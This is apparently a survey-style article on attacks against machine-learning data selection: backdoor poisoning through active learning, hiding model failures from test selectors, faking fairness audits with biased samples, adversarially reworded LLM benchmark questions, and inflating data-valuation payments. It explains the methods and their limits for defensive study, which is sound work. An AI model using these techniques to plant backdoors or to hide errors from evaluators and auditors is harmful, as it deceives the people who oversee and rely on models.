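ALA's threat model assumes the attacker has the model's parameters, and the attack seems to need the exact model. When Zhi and colleagues built poison on one model and submitted it to another, it was selected no more often than at random. Attack success also fell to about the level of random selection, and three common techniques for making attacks transfer between models didn't help.

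For the hospital, this means a clinic would need the hospital's current model rather than an X-ray classifier it trained itself. The clinic might have that model if, for example, the hospital gives every clinic a copy to screen scans on site. But it would need the latest version each time it submitted scans, since retraining changes the scores.

The clinic may not need the model's parameters, though, because with SIG every step of ALA uses only the probabilities that the model outputs. A clinic that could send images to the hospital's model and see those probabilities could run the same search. With 50 poisoned images, 100 variants and 15 repetitions, the search would take 75,000 queries, plus those for the initial ranking. Five repetitions, which worked about as well on CIFAR-10, would take 25,000. The hospital could block this by limiting queries or returning only a label, although labels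 alone can be enough for an attacker who can make a very large number of queries, as in Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues' earlier attack.

ALA also ranks the whole pool to find its starting images. A single clinic sees only its own scans, so it would have fewer confusing images to start from. It would also have to determine the true class of each one, which for chest X-rays requires a radiologist.

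### An unusual pool

Zhi and colleagues kept corrupting each test image until the original model misclassified it, so the pool contained only images that the model got wrong. An accurate hospital model, however, would get most of its new scans right.

This could make the attack look either stronger or weaker. Models are usually less certain about images they misclassify, so the poisoned images probably had more competition for selection than they would in an ordinary pool. However, the attacker also had plenty of confusing images to start from. The poisoned images may also have had more influence on training, because a model learns little from the label of an image it already recognises. When it gets an image wrong, it has to change, and may learn the trigger in the process. Running the same attack on a pool with, say, 5% errors would show which effect matters more.

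### Would anyone notice?

The SIG stripes used by Zhi and colleagues should be easy to see on a plain background, such as the sky behind an aeroplane, although they describe their triggers as imperceptible. They give the stripes an amplitude of 50 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. A mid-grey patch with a brightness of 128 would therefore vary between 78 and 178, which is 39% of the full range. The pattern has six cycles across the image, so it repeats about every five pixels on a CIFAR-10 picture, which is 32 pixels wide.

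The CL trigger's adversarial perturbation can change each pixel value by up to 32, or about 13% of the range. Research on adversarial examples for CIFAR-10 commonly uses a limit of 8.

The claim that annotators wouldn't detect the poison is untested, because the labels in these experiments came from the datasets and no annotator saw the poisoned images. An annotator might accept them. The unpoisoned images in the pool were also blurred or noisy, so stripes might look like one more kind of damage, and someone labelling hundreds of tiny pictures may not care what caused it. However, a radiologist would probably question a chest X-ray with regular stripes across it.

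Counting the labels in a batch could reveal that something was wrong, even if each image looked fine by itself. If the CIFAR-10 pool contains all 10,000 test images, 0.5% poison is 50 images, and the first batch is 100 images. Entropy selected 89.4% of the poison in the first round, so about 45 of those 100 images were poisoned, all from the same class. At 1.0% poison, about 73 of the 100 would be poisoned. A random batch would contain about ten images from that class.

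An uneven batch wouldn't prove an attack, because active learning can produce one without an attack, as it did with the first batch in Akter and colleagues' kidney study. A hospital that raised an alarm over every uneven batch would raise many false alarms. It could instead check whether most of the extra scans came from one clinic or shared a visible pattern.

Timing would help with this check. Almost all the poisoned images that ALA got selected were chosen in the first round, because the attack was tuned to the model at that point. An attacker could try to be less obvious by submitting a few images each month, tuned to each new model. Zhi and colleagues didn't test this slower attack, which would require repeated access to the model.

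### Staying out of the labelled batch

ALA makes examples look uncertain, but a malware author may want the detector to classify a disguised malicious app as harmless with high confidence. An uncertain result could lead an analyst to label the app, and the detector could then learn to recognise the disguise.

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, tested attacks on Android malware detectors. Each month, most of the detectors selected the 400 apps they were least confident about for analysts to label. The attacker knew the detector and disguised malware by adding pieces of code from harmless apps. In one version, the attacker stopped once the detector classified the app as harmless. In the other, the attacker kept adding code until the detector was also too confident to send the app for labelling, estimating the confidence cutoff from its average over the previous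 six months.

Labelling disguised malware for retraining helped some detectors. Attacks on one detector, DRMD, succeeded essentially every time when its retraining data contained no disguised malware. When the data did contain some, and the attacker made no effort to avoid labelling, the success rate fell to 26.0%.

Trying to keep malware out of the batch that analysts label had mixed results for the attacker. Against a detector called HCC, it raised the attacker's success rate from 82.9% to 90.9% and lowered HCC's F1 score, which combines missed malware and false alarms, from 7.2% to 2.8%. Against DRMD, it lowered the attacker's success rate from 26.0% to 20.7%. An attacker would therefore have to know the detector well to predict whether avoiding the analysts will help.

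### Diversity and mixed criteria

*Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, a 2019 review, lists several alternatives to labeling the most uncertain sample: labeling the most unusual one, one chosen at random, or the one most likely to belong to a category that analysts care about. Other methods aim for diversity or combine it with uncertainty. *Balancing Uncertainty and Diversity of Samples* (2026) reports that one such combination reached 86.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 using 30% of the training data, 7% more than a coreset method. The paper warns that active learning may be vulnerable to poisoning, but it focuses on accuracy.

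No attack published in 2025 or 2026 appears to target an acquisition function that selects for diversity, or for diversity and uncertainty together. Zhi and colleagues suggest that such an attack is possible and leave it to future work. In *Active Poisoning* (2024), the closest match by name, the attacker groups brain recordings into clusters and poisons the recording nearest the centre of each, so diversity guides the attacker's choice rather than the victim's.

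A diversity rule such as k-Center Greedy would make it harder for an attacker to get many similar examples selected. Suppose a clinic submits 50 scans with the same trigger, and the model's features for them are all similar. Once k-Center Greedy selects one, the other 49 rank lower because they are close to a selected scan. To get all 50 selected, the clinic would have to give them very different features while keeping the trigger similar enough for the model to learn.

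Selecting for diversity may still be vulnerable to poisoning. k-Center Greedy favours outliers, so it would have a good chance of selecting a few extreme poisoned scans, and the SVHN results suggest that a small share of poison can be enough to plant a backdoor when the trigger is strong. An experiment with the SIG trigger and k-Center Greedy could measure how many poisoned images are selected and whether they still plant the backdoor.

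The closest recent evidence is *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026), which attacked two selectors that look for unusual samples. The victim's analysts could inspect the 500 most unusual programs out of several thousand. The attacker wanted malware that the classifier would classify as harmless and the selector would not select. The attacker knew only 10% of the original training data and built substitute models from it.

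One of the selectors, CADE, uses a neural network to place programs in a feature space. It then measures how far a program is from the centre of each class, dᵢ(x), and compares this with mᵢ, the median distance for that class's training examples:

A(x) = min over classes i of |dᵢ(x) − mᵢ| / (c·mᵢ)

where c is a constant. A program scores high, and goes to an analyst, only if its distance is unusual for every class. To avoid inspection, malware has to sit at an ordinary distance from the centre of at least one class, such as harmless software.

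Bigger changes to the malware generally made it better at fooling the classifier, but past a certain point they made the combined attack less effective. The malware moved so far into the region the classifier labeled harmless that CADE marked it as unusual. The other selector, Transcendent, measures how far a program is from a decision boundary, so malware deep in the harmless region could pass as ordinary even if CADE would flag it.

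Unlike ALA, these attacks partly carried over from substitute models to the victim's model. One possible reason is that models differ less in which programs they classify as clearly harmless than in which ones they classify with uncertainty. That would make it easier to keep data out of a labelled batch than to get it in, but no experiment has compared the two directly.

Yang and colleagues also poisoned the selectors by adding a trigger to harmless programs that the victim would use for retraining. More poison sometimes made the attack less effective. With one small version of CADE's network, increasing the poison from 100 to 1,000 programs raised the average distance between triggered malware and the centre of the harmless class from 1.15 to 2.33. The researchers attribute this to the network moving the poisoned programs away from the crowded centre, where it has too little room to tell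 them apart. Every program added for retraining in these tests came from the attacker, so the tests show what poison does after selection, but not how much of it would have been selected over unpoisoned programs.

Selectors that mix criteria have been tested even less. Miller, Hu and colleagues tried one that randomly switched between uncertainty and a measure of how much a label would help, and their attack did less damage. But the attacker had prepared points only for the uncertainty rule. An attacker who knew about the mix could look for points that score well on both.

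Choosing examples partly by uncertainty may also make poison less effective once it is selected. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* tested attackers who knew that the defender used uncertainty to choose a clean coreset, and so poisoned the 5% of images with the highest uncertainty. Attack success fell because the backdoor was harder to learn from images that were already difficult. Those attackers could change labels, so the result may not apply to clean-label attacks like ALA, which also starts from the images that most confuse a model.

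## Choosing test cases

Finding a model's failures and estimating its accuracy require different test samples, as the hospital example showed. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 unlabelled scans, the model misclassifies 50 of them, and the radiologists have time to label 100. A random sample of 100 will contain five failures on average, which gives an accuracy estimate of about 95%, with a standard error of about two percentage points. A selector designed to find failures might include 40 of them in its 100 scans. Engineers would then have eight times as many failures to study, but anyone who mistook the batch for a random sample would conclude that the model is only 60% accurate.

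Some selectors try to estimate a model's accuracy with fewer labels than random sampling needs. *Evaluating the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes two. Cross entropy-based sampling (CES) looks for a small subset that produces nearly the same pattern of activity inside the network as the whole pool. Practical accuracy estimation (PACE) groups similar inputs into clusters and samples from each cluster in proportion to its size.

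### Three assumptions about failures

Selectors that look for failures need some idea of what a failure looks like before anyone has labelled it. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, reasoned that a network is likely to be wrong when it gives similar probabilities to every class. Their score, the Gini score, is

G(x) = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

The Gini score is the chance that two labels drawn independently from the model's probabilities would differ. A prediction of (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.18, and a prediction of (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.5, the maximum for two classes. The three scans in the earlier table of uncertainty measures would score 0.04, 0.55 and 0.66, so the Gini score would select scan C, as entropy did. DeepGini needs only the model's outputs, so a hospital could use it on a model it bought and can't inspect.

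Surprise adequacy assumes instead that failures are unlike the training data. Huang, Bu and colleagues, in *Neuron Sensitivity-Guided Test Case Selection*, describe it as a search for inputs whose activity inside the network differs from what the model has learned. The distance-based version is

DSA(x) = distₐ / dist_b

where distₐ is the distance from x to the nearest training example of the class the model predicted, and dist_b is the distance to the nearest example of a different class. If the model calls a scan "normal", and the scan lies 2 units from the nearest normal training scan and 8 from the nearest abnormal one, it scores 0.25. If the distances are 6 and 3, it scores 2 and goes near the top of the list.

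DeepGD adds an assumption about how failures relate to each other. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *DeepGD*, point out that many wrong predictions can have the same cause. Thirty misread scans from one badly calibrated scanner tell the engineers little more than three would. DeepGD therefore looks for a set of inputs with a high average Gini score and high diversity, which it measures as

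GD(S) = det(F Fᵀ)

where each row of F holds the image features of one input in the set S. The determinant is the squared volume of the shape that those rows span. For two feature vectors of length 1, it is 1 if they are at right angles, 0.75 if the angle between them is 60°, and 0 if they are identical. A genetic algorithm starts with random sets and repeatedly recombines them to find good trade-offs between uncertainty and diversity.

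Aghababaeyan and colleagues clustered misclassified images by their features and treated each cluster as one fault, to count distinct causes. DeepGD found up to 4 percentage points more faults than the next best method. This count may favour DeepGD somewhat, since a method that selects images with varied features will tend to reach more clusters.

### Hidden failures and wasted labels

All three methods can miss a failure that doesn't fit their assumptions, and an attacker can try to create one. The attacker needs an input that the model gets wrong and the selector ranks below the cutoff. Against DeepGini, this means an input that the model gets wrong with high confidence. The maker of a faulty scanner would have a motive to do this, as it did when the hospital was choosing scans for training.

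An attacker can also use up the labelling budget with decoys, which are inputs that the model gets right but the selector ranks highly. Against DeepGini, a decoy is a correctly classified scan for which the model gives the classes almost equal probabilities. Decoys displace real failures from the batch without changing the failures themselves.

In the earlier example, DeepGini's top 100 of the 1,000 scans included 40 of the 50 failures. Suppose an attacker alters 30 of those 40 so that the model gives the same wrong answers with near certainty. The altered scans drop to the bottom of the ranking, and the next 30 scans move into the top 100. If the scans that replace them include two of the remaining failures, the radiologists find 12 failures instead of 40, which makes the model's test results look much better even though its accuracy hasn't changed.

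In a separate attack, an attacker alters 100 correctly classified scans from below the cutoff so that their scores are close to the maximum. These scans fill the whole batch, so the radiologists find no failures. The table also gives the test relative coverage, which is the number of failures found divided by the smaller of the number of failures in the pool and the number of labels.

| Pool of 1,000 scans, 50 failures | Failures found by DeepGini | Test relative coverage | Average found by a random draw |
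|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 40 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 30 failures made confident | 12 | 0.24 | 5 |
| 100 decoys | 0 | 0 | 5 |

An attacker can hide failures by altering one scan per failure. Filling the batch with decoys takes one altered scan per label, so a larger labeling budget requires more decoys. Hiding failures also leaves less evidence because nobody looks at the hidden scans, whereas a radiologist reviews every decoy and may wonder why so many odd scans turned out to be fine.

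The random draw doesn't depend on the score, so it would include three of the 30 hidden failures on average and miss all of them about 4% of the time.

### Skewing an accuracy estimate

If the hospital estimates accuracy instead, an attacker wants the labelled sample to contain the wrong proportion of failures. The hospital might group scans into clusters and label the scans nearest the centre of each. A supplier could then try to move its failures to the edges of the clusters, where the hospital wouldn't pick them. This attack is hypothetical, and the supplier would need to know how the network groups scans.

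A cruder attack works even against random selection. Suppose the model misclassifies 50 scans in a pool of 1,000. If a supplier adds 1,000 easy scans that the model classifies correctly, its accuracy on the pool rises from 95% to 97.5%. A random sample would still give an unbiased estimate of accuracy on the pool, but the pool no longer represents the patients the hospital cares about.

### How far detection falls on hard data

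Hu and colleagues measured how badly test selection fails on confident errors and on uncertain inputs that the model gets right. They tested eight methods for finding failures, including DeepGini and distance-based surprise adequacy, along with CES, PACE and random selection. They trained two models on each of five image datasets (MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of traffic signs).

They made the difficult images with a genetic algorithm that repeatedly changed an image's contrast or brightness, or added blur or noise, and kept the versions closest to the goal. On most datasets, an error counted as confident if the model gave the wrong answer a probability above 0.95. A correct answer counted as uncertain if its probability was at most 0.5 and the next class was almost as probable. For each test, they added as many of these images as there were labels available, which was 10% of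 the size of the original test set.

| Method | Ordinary test data | With uncertain correct images | With confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| DeepGini | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Adaptive test selection (ATS) | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Distance-based surprise adequacy | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Random | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

The figures are test relative coverage, averaged over the ten models. The uncertain correct images reduced DeepGini to roughly the level of random selection, and maximum probability (also called least confidence) did worse than random. ATS was the most robust, probably because it selects inputs with different patterns of confusion between classes, rather than only the most uncertain ones.

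Hu and colleagues report that coverage fell by an average of 52.49% with images that the model classified correctly but with uncertainty, and by 39.80% with images that it misclassified confidently. The second figure is probably too high, because the paper gives two different baselines for each of two methods, MCP and TestRank. Using the lower baselines, the average drop is about 26%.

The drop also needs careful interpretation because the researchers added confident errors to the pool rather than hiding existing ones. One of the SVHN models made 415 errors on the original 10,000 images. DeepGini found about 300 errors both before and after the addition, but its coverage fell from 0.73 to 0.30 because the pool now held 1,000 more errors and it found almost none of them. On CIFAR-100, where both models already made more errors than there were labels, DeepGini's coverage didn't change. The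 confident errors therefore didn't stop DeepGini from finding other failures.

Hu and colleagues measured how unreliable the selectors are on hard data, and say they weren't trying to attack them. A real attacker would face limits that they didn't. Their algorithm used the true label of every image and could evaluate up to 40,000 variants of each one, and they could add as many images as the entire labelling budget covered. A clinic that supplies a fifth of the pool and can't query the model would probably do less damage. But they used the same kinds of images against every method, while an attacker who knew that the hospital used ATS could design decoys for it.

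### Later tests with adversarial inputs

More recent work has mostly treated adversarial inputs as failures for a selector to find. Rahman and Eisty (2025), in *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning*, rank adversarial inputs by how often small changes to a substitute model alter its output, so that testers can run the most promising ones first. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) tests its method on a mixture of four standard attacks.

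The most detailed comparison comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*. They built pools of inputs, half ordinary and half from standard attacks on the model. They measured the average percentage of fault detection (APFD), which is higher when failures come earlier in the ranking. A random order scores about 50%.

DeepGini's APFD fell from 83.7% to 51.6% on Fashion-MNIST, from 77.2% to 49.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 88.7% to 50.3% on SVHN. All three results were no better than shuffling the inputs. The drops slightly exaggerate the damage, because no ranking can score above 75% when half the pool consists of failures, but the comparison with shuffling is still valid.

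DeepGini did much better on the other three datasets, scoring 84.3% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet and 75.8% and 82.7% on two text datasets. The ImageNet result may reflect the attacks more than DeepGini's performance. A score of 84.3% is possible only if fewer than a third of the inputs were failures, so the model must have classified more than a third of the attacked images correctly.

Newer methods didn't reliably solve the problem. *FAST* (2024) is designed to expose high-confidence errors by removing noisy features before calculating uncertainty, but in this comparison it scored between 49% and 52% on the three datasets where DeepGini failed. An old method that counts how many neurons an input activates scored 63.5% on the attacked Fashion-MNIST pool and 69.4% on SVHN, but only 31.9% on ordinary Fashion-MNIST images. Li and colleagues suggest that the attacks happen to activate neurons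 that ordinary images rarely activate.

DuFP, the paper's own method, combines two scores. One is high when another class is nearly as plausible as the predicted class, and the other when the input is far from training examples of the predicted class. DuFP came first in 14 of 18 comparisons. To hide a failure from it, an attacker would have to place the input well away from other classes and among the training examples of the wrong class, which should be harder than just making the model confident. The experiments don't show how much harder, because the attacks aimed to change the model's answer, not the input's place in the ranking.

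### When the developer chooses the tests

The hospital may have to rely on test results from the company that sells the model instead of choosing its own tests. The company could estimate accuracy using activations from several layers of the network and report the most flattering result. When Hu and colleagues estimated accuracy from 50 to 180 labels, the best method depended on which layer they used. CES gave the best estimate more often than random selection with the second-to-last hidden layer (44% of the time compared with 38%), but less often with the layer before it (34% compared with 39%).

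It could also choose the evidence directly. Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019), in *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, studied a decision-maker who publishes some of its past decisions to show that it treats two groups equally. An auditor measures fairness as demographic parity, which is the difference between the groups' approval rates:

DP = |P(approved | group 1) − P(approved | group 0)|

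In one simulated example, incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A lender approves people in group 1 if their income is above 0.3, but people in group 0 only if it is above 0.5, so it approves 70% of group 1 and 50% of group 0. To hide the gap, the lender can publish a sample of genuine records in which both groups have a 60% approval rate.

The sample might still look suspicious, because it contains too many people with high incomes from group 0 and too many with low incomes from group 1. The lender therefore chooses records that meet the required approval rates while keeping the sample as similar as possible to the full data. Fukuchi and colleagues write this as

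minimise W(μ, ν), subject to the required number of records in each combination of group and decision

Here ν is the distribution that gives every record an equal chance of publication, μ is the biased alternative, and W is the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Standard software solved this problem in a few seconds for datasets of up to a few thousand records.

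The lender published 200 of 1,000 records, and an auditor with 200 independent records compared the income distributions of the two sets. At an approval rate of 60%, the auditor's tests flagged the published sample about 5% of the time, as often as they would flag an honest one. The method also worked on 5,278 records from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. There, the biased sample of 2,000 records was about as close to the auditor's data as a random sample was.

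In the lending example, the difficulty of detecting the fraud depends on the sample size, although Fukuchi and colleagues conclude that this kind of fraud is very difficult to detect in practice. If the lender fakes an approval rate of 60%, then 40% of the published group 0 records have incomes below 0.5, compared with 50% in the population. The two distributions therefore differ by at least 0.1 at that point, however carefully the lender chooses the records. With about 100 people per group in each sample, the auditor's test detects only differences of about 0.19 or more. With 1,000, it detects differences as small as about 0.06, so the auditor would probably catch the same fraud.

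The auditor's independent records showed people's incomes and groups but not the lender's decisions about them. An auditor who could submit those 200 people to the lender's system could measure the gap directly, without the published sample.

The same method could presumably hide a medical model's errors. A company could set how many correct and incorrect predictions to include from each age group, rather than balancing approvals between groups, and choose scans that look typical of its full test set. Because the company would choose the test cases itself, it wouldn't need to fool a separate selector.

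### Altered benchmark questions

Buyers of language models often compare them using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, tried to reword questions so that one model would score lower while its competitors' scores stayed the same. They used 285 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects, and three small open models: Qwen2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They had full access to all three models.

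Their most effective method replaced individual words while trying to preserve the meaning. When Qwen2 was the target, its accuracy fell from 74% to 52%, Llama's from 69% to 60%, and Mistral's from 59% to 51%, which moved Qwen2 from first place to second. The researchers then accepted a change only if the target answered wrongly and the other models answered correctly. When Mistral was the target under this rule, its accuracy fell from 59% to 46%, while Qwen2 stayed at 74% and Llama rose from 69% to 71%. Several other results with this rule are weaker evidence because they come only from chemistry questions.

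In another experiment, a separate language model wrote several paraphrases of each question, and the researchers kept those that hurt the target model without changing the other models' answers. After three rounds of training the paraphrasing model on these examples, the accuracy of the target, Qwen2.5-7B, fell ten points to 71%. The paper says that the other models' accuracy changed by no more than two points, but its results show a four-point drop for Llama. Raising the target's score was harder. The target gained five points, but Llama lost 16.

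These attacks alter test items but don't influence which items a selector chooses. Someone who keeps the original benchmark can detect an altered item by comparing the two versions. A biased choice of items can do similar damage, but this comparison wouldn't reveal it because the text of each item is unchanged.

Suppose two models each answer 70% of 1,000 questions correctly. Both are right on 550 and both are wrong on 150. Only model A is right on another 150, and only model B is right on the last 150. A representative benchmark of 300 questions would include 45 that only A gets right and 45 that only B gets right. If someone replaces 15 of the questions that only B gets right with 15 more that only A gets right, A scores 75% and B scores 65%. All 300 questions are genuine, so checking them one by one would not reveal the swap. An auditor would need to see the full pool and the selection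 rule.

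## Pricing data by its contribution

The hospital in the earlier example wants to pay its five clinics according to how much their scans improved the model. Data attribution estimates how much each training example or supplier contributed to a model, and data valuation turns that estimate into a price.

Most valuation rules start from a function v(C), the benefit of a model trained only on scans from a group of clinics C. The hospital could use its 500 reference X-rays to measure this benefit as the model's gain in accuracy over guessing. Let N be the set of all n clinics.

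Leave-one-out, the simplest rule, values clinic i at the benefit the hospital loses by training without it:

φᵢ = v(N) − v(N without i)

This requires one extra training run per clinic, but it can badly undervalue overlapping data. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018), by Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, gives the example of two sellers with identical data. Removing either seller alone changes nothing, so both receive zero, even if the model depends entirely on their data.

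The Shapley value avoids this by considering every group that a clinic could join:

φᵢ = Σ over groups C without i of [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

If the clinics arrive one at a time in random order, the first bracket is the probability that exactly the clinics in C arrive before clinic i. A clinic's Shapley value is therefore the average benefit it adds when it arrives. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions: the values add up to v(N) (balance), suppliers who contribute equally get equal amounts (symmetry), suppliers who add nothing get nothing, and a supplier's value for two tasks combined is the sum of its values for each. Computing it exactly requires evaluating every possible group, and the number of groups doubles with each additional supplier. Five clinics form 32 groups and 20 clinics form more than a million, so large markets would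 have to estimate the average from a sample.

The influence function needs no retraining. It uses the finished model to estimate how much the loss L on a reference scan t would fall if a training scan z counted slightly more:

I(z, t) = ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, and H, the Hessian, describes the curvature of the average training loss. The influence is positive when learning from z also reduces the loss on t. (Many papers put a minus sign in front, which gives the change in loss instead of the reduction.) Most of the computation comes from H, which has a trillion entries for a model with a million parameters, so large models need approximations.

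### Copies and false names

Suppose clinics A and B hold the same useful data, and either copy gives the hospital a benefit of 1. Whichever clinic arrives first adds the whole benefit and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Clinic A then opens a second account and submits its data again. Each of the three accounts now has a one-in-three chance of arriving first, so clinic A gets 2/3 and clinic B gets 1/3, although the model hasn't improved. With k accounts, clinic A would receive k/(k + 1) of the payment, or 90% with nine accounts.

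Changing the formula won't solve this problem if the new formula keeps symmetry and balance. Symmetry requires equal payments to all three accounts, and balance requires the payments to add up to 1, so each account still gets 1/3.

The Banzhaf value does not satisfy balance. It averages a clinic's added benefit over all the groups the clinic could join, without the Shapley weights. With three identical accounts, each account adds benefit only to the empty group, which is one of the four possible groups of other accounts, so it gets 1/4.

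| Rule | Honest payments (A, B) | Payments after A opens a second account (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Shapley | 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/3 |
| Banzhaf | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/4 |
| Banzhaf, rescaled to add up to 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/3 |

If a hospital has a fixed sum to distribute and rescales the Banzhaf values to spend all of it, the copying pays off again (last row).

In *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (2020), Han, Wooldridge and colleagues call a payment rule replication-robust if a supplier who submits copies of its data never earns more in total than it would with the original alone. They show that the Shapley value fails this test when data has diminishing returns, meaning that each addition is worth less the more data the buyer already has. Their alternative, Robust Shapley, still pays suppliers equally for equal contributions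 and pays nothing to those who add nothing, but the payments may add up to less than the model's full value.

This robustness can reduce the honest supplier's payment. A symmetric rule that holds clinic A to 1/2 across two accounts can pay at most 1/4 per account, so clinic B also gets at most 1/4. Under the Shapley value, clinic B would have received 1/3 after the same attack. Clinic A no longer profits from copying, but under the Banzhaf value it can still halve clinic B's payment without reducing its own.

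Another approach is to pay less for data that resembles other data in the market. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) describes how *A Marketplace for Data* does this by reducing Shapley values according to similarity. Two clinics that independently scan similar patients could then lose money because their data looks copied. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* instead changes the function v, in a market where no participant receives another's data.

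### Splitting without copying

A supplier can also profit from false names without copying anything. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) gives an example in which data from suppliers A and B is worth nothing separately and 1 together, so each supplier has a Shapley value of 1/2. Supplier A then splits its data between two accounts so that the model needs all three parts. Each part now earns 1/3, and supplier A again collects 2/3. This could happen if, for instance, supplier A's accounts hold two halves of a translation dataset that are useful only as a pair.

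More generally, if all n suppliers are essential and one splits into k accounts that are all essential, its payment is multiplied by nk/(n + k − 1). With five suppliers and two accounts, the payment rises by 67% (a factor of 10/6). Burnat and Davidson conclude that no payment rule can both give every reported account its exact Shapley value and prevent suppliers from gaining by using false names.

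Their defence, the quotient semivalue, changes what the rule counts as a supplier:

1. Link records that seem to have the same origin, using evidence such as file hashes, source labels or similar features.
2. Treat each linked group as one unit and replace its copies with a representative.
3. Calculate Shapley values (or a related measure) for the groups instead of the accounts.
4. Divide each group's value among the accounts that supplied it.

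The test used synthetic data from eight suppliers with 60 examples each. The table shows the attacker's payment divided by what it would have been paid for acting honestly, so 1 means the attack gained nothing.

| Attack | Ordinary Shapley | Grouped by very similar features | Grouped by true owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting data among three accounts | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Submitting exact copies through several accounts | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
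| Submitting near-copies through several accounts | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Comparing features reveals copied records but can't show that two accounts with different records belong to the same person. Showing that requires evidence about ownership, such as identity checks or links between accounts.

Grouping too much can make the attack more profitable. With a looser similarity threshold, the attacker's gain from splitting rose to 1.84, because the method wrongly merged data from independent suppliers. If the accounts in a merged group share its value equally, an attacker with more accounts gets a larger part of it. In a test with many deliberately introduced false merges, the gain reached 2.46.

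The right threshold also depends on the type of data. On CIFAR-10 images, similarity thresholds of 0.90 and above removed the gain from near-copies. On news articles, the defence worked at 0.90 and below, because the altered copies were only about 0.92 similar to the originals and higher thresholds missed them.

Charging a fee for each account could limit splitting, since each extra account earns the attacker less than the one before. In the two-supplier example, the second account adds 1/6 to the attacker's payment and the third adds 1/12. The hospital can defend itself more easily because it presumably has contracts with its five clinics and knows who owns them. An open market where anyone can register is more exposed to splitting.

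### Making data look influential

Attackers can also inflate their payment with a single account by altering the data. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, studied a developer who periodically buys new training data and pays for individual examples. For each validation example, the developer ranks all the training examples by contribution and pays a fixed amount to the top k. The attacker's share of the payments is

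c = (paid places won by the attacker) / (k × number of validation examples)

This rule selects examples under a budget. An example that scores just below the cutoff earns nothing, so a small increase in its score can earn a full payment.

In the experiments, k was 100. The attackers could make only small changes to real examples and couldn't see the developer's training data, model parameters or contribution scores. However, most of the developer's data stayed the same between purchases, so information about the previous model was still useful.

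In the Shadow Attack, the attacker gathers data from the same distribution as the developer's and trains several imitation models on it, adding its own examples each time. It then adjusts those examples to increase their estimated contribution on a separate validation set. To save computation, the attacker keeps the imitation models fixed and estimates contribution with the product of two gradients, ∇L(t)·∇L(z), which is the influence formula without H.

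The Outlier Attack only needs to query the developer's previous model. It works because many attribution methods tend to score unusual examples highly. If a model fits a training example badly, the gradient ∇L(z) is usually large, which can make the influence score large too. The attacker therefore uses standard methods for fooling classifiers to alter an image until the model is less confident in the correct label. The attacker keeps that label, because a mislabelled example would probably look harmful rather than valuable.

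The developer will train a new model before calculating payments, so the altered examples must score highly on a model the attacker has never queried. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, changing one of n training examples shifts the influence scores by an amount of order 1/n. With a large dataset, a high score on the old model should therefore change little after retraining.

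The Outlier Attack's largest gain was against a logistic regression model of handwritten digits, with payments based on influence functions:

| Attacker's share of the data | Payment share before | Payment share after | Ratio | Validation images where the attacker won more / equal / fewer paid places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98% | 0.98% | 6.31% | 643.9% | 98.0% / 1.7% / 0.3% |

The ratio is the new share divided by the old one, so 200% means the share doubled. If the developer had €100,000 to distribute, this attacker's income would rise from €980 to €6,310.

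Across the experiments, the ratio ranged from just over 200% to 456% for the Shadow Attack and from 185% to about 643% for the Outlier Attack. The 456% figure may be wrong, because the payment shares reported with it, 0.98% and 4.77%, give a ratio of 487%. When the developer used Shapley values instead of influence functions, the ratios were 286% and 195%. The Outlier Attack also worked on a small language model trained on Shakespeare, where the attacker's share rose from 0.35% to 0.92%.

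Random noise of the same size as the Outlier Attack's changes had little effect in two of three image experiments. In the third, with the ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, the noise raised the attacker's share from 0.95% to 1.25%. The attack raised it to 1.76%, so part of that increase may have come from changing the images at all, rather than from the specific changes the attack made.

The Shadow Attack didn't need an exact copy of the developer's model. It reached 217% against ResNet-18 with imitation models of the same type and 206% with a smaller network, ResNet-9. By contrast, Zhi and colleagues' attack on active learning seemed to need the exact model. A clinic that can't see the hospital's model might therefore find it easier to inflate its payment than to get poisoned data labelled.

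A higher score results in overpayment only if the altered data didn't improve the model by a corresponding amount. The developer could check this by retraining with the original versions of the same examples and comparing accuracy. Retraining would be too expensive to do for every purchase, but the developer could do it for a few suppliers whose payments suddenly increased.

### Misreporting in federated learning

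In federated learning, clients train on their own data and send model updates to a server, which never sees the data. To calculate Shapley values, the server may need to know how well the model would perform with many subsets of the data. It then has to ask the clients to train on each subset, and it can't easily check that they did.

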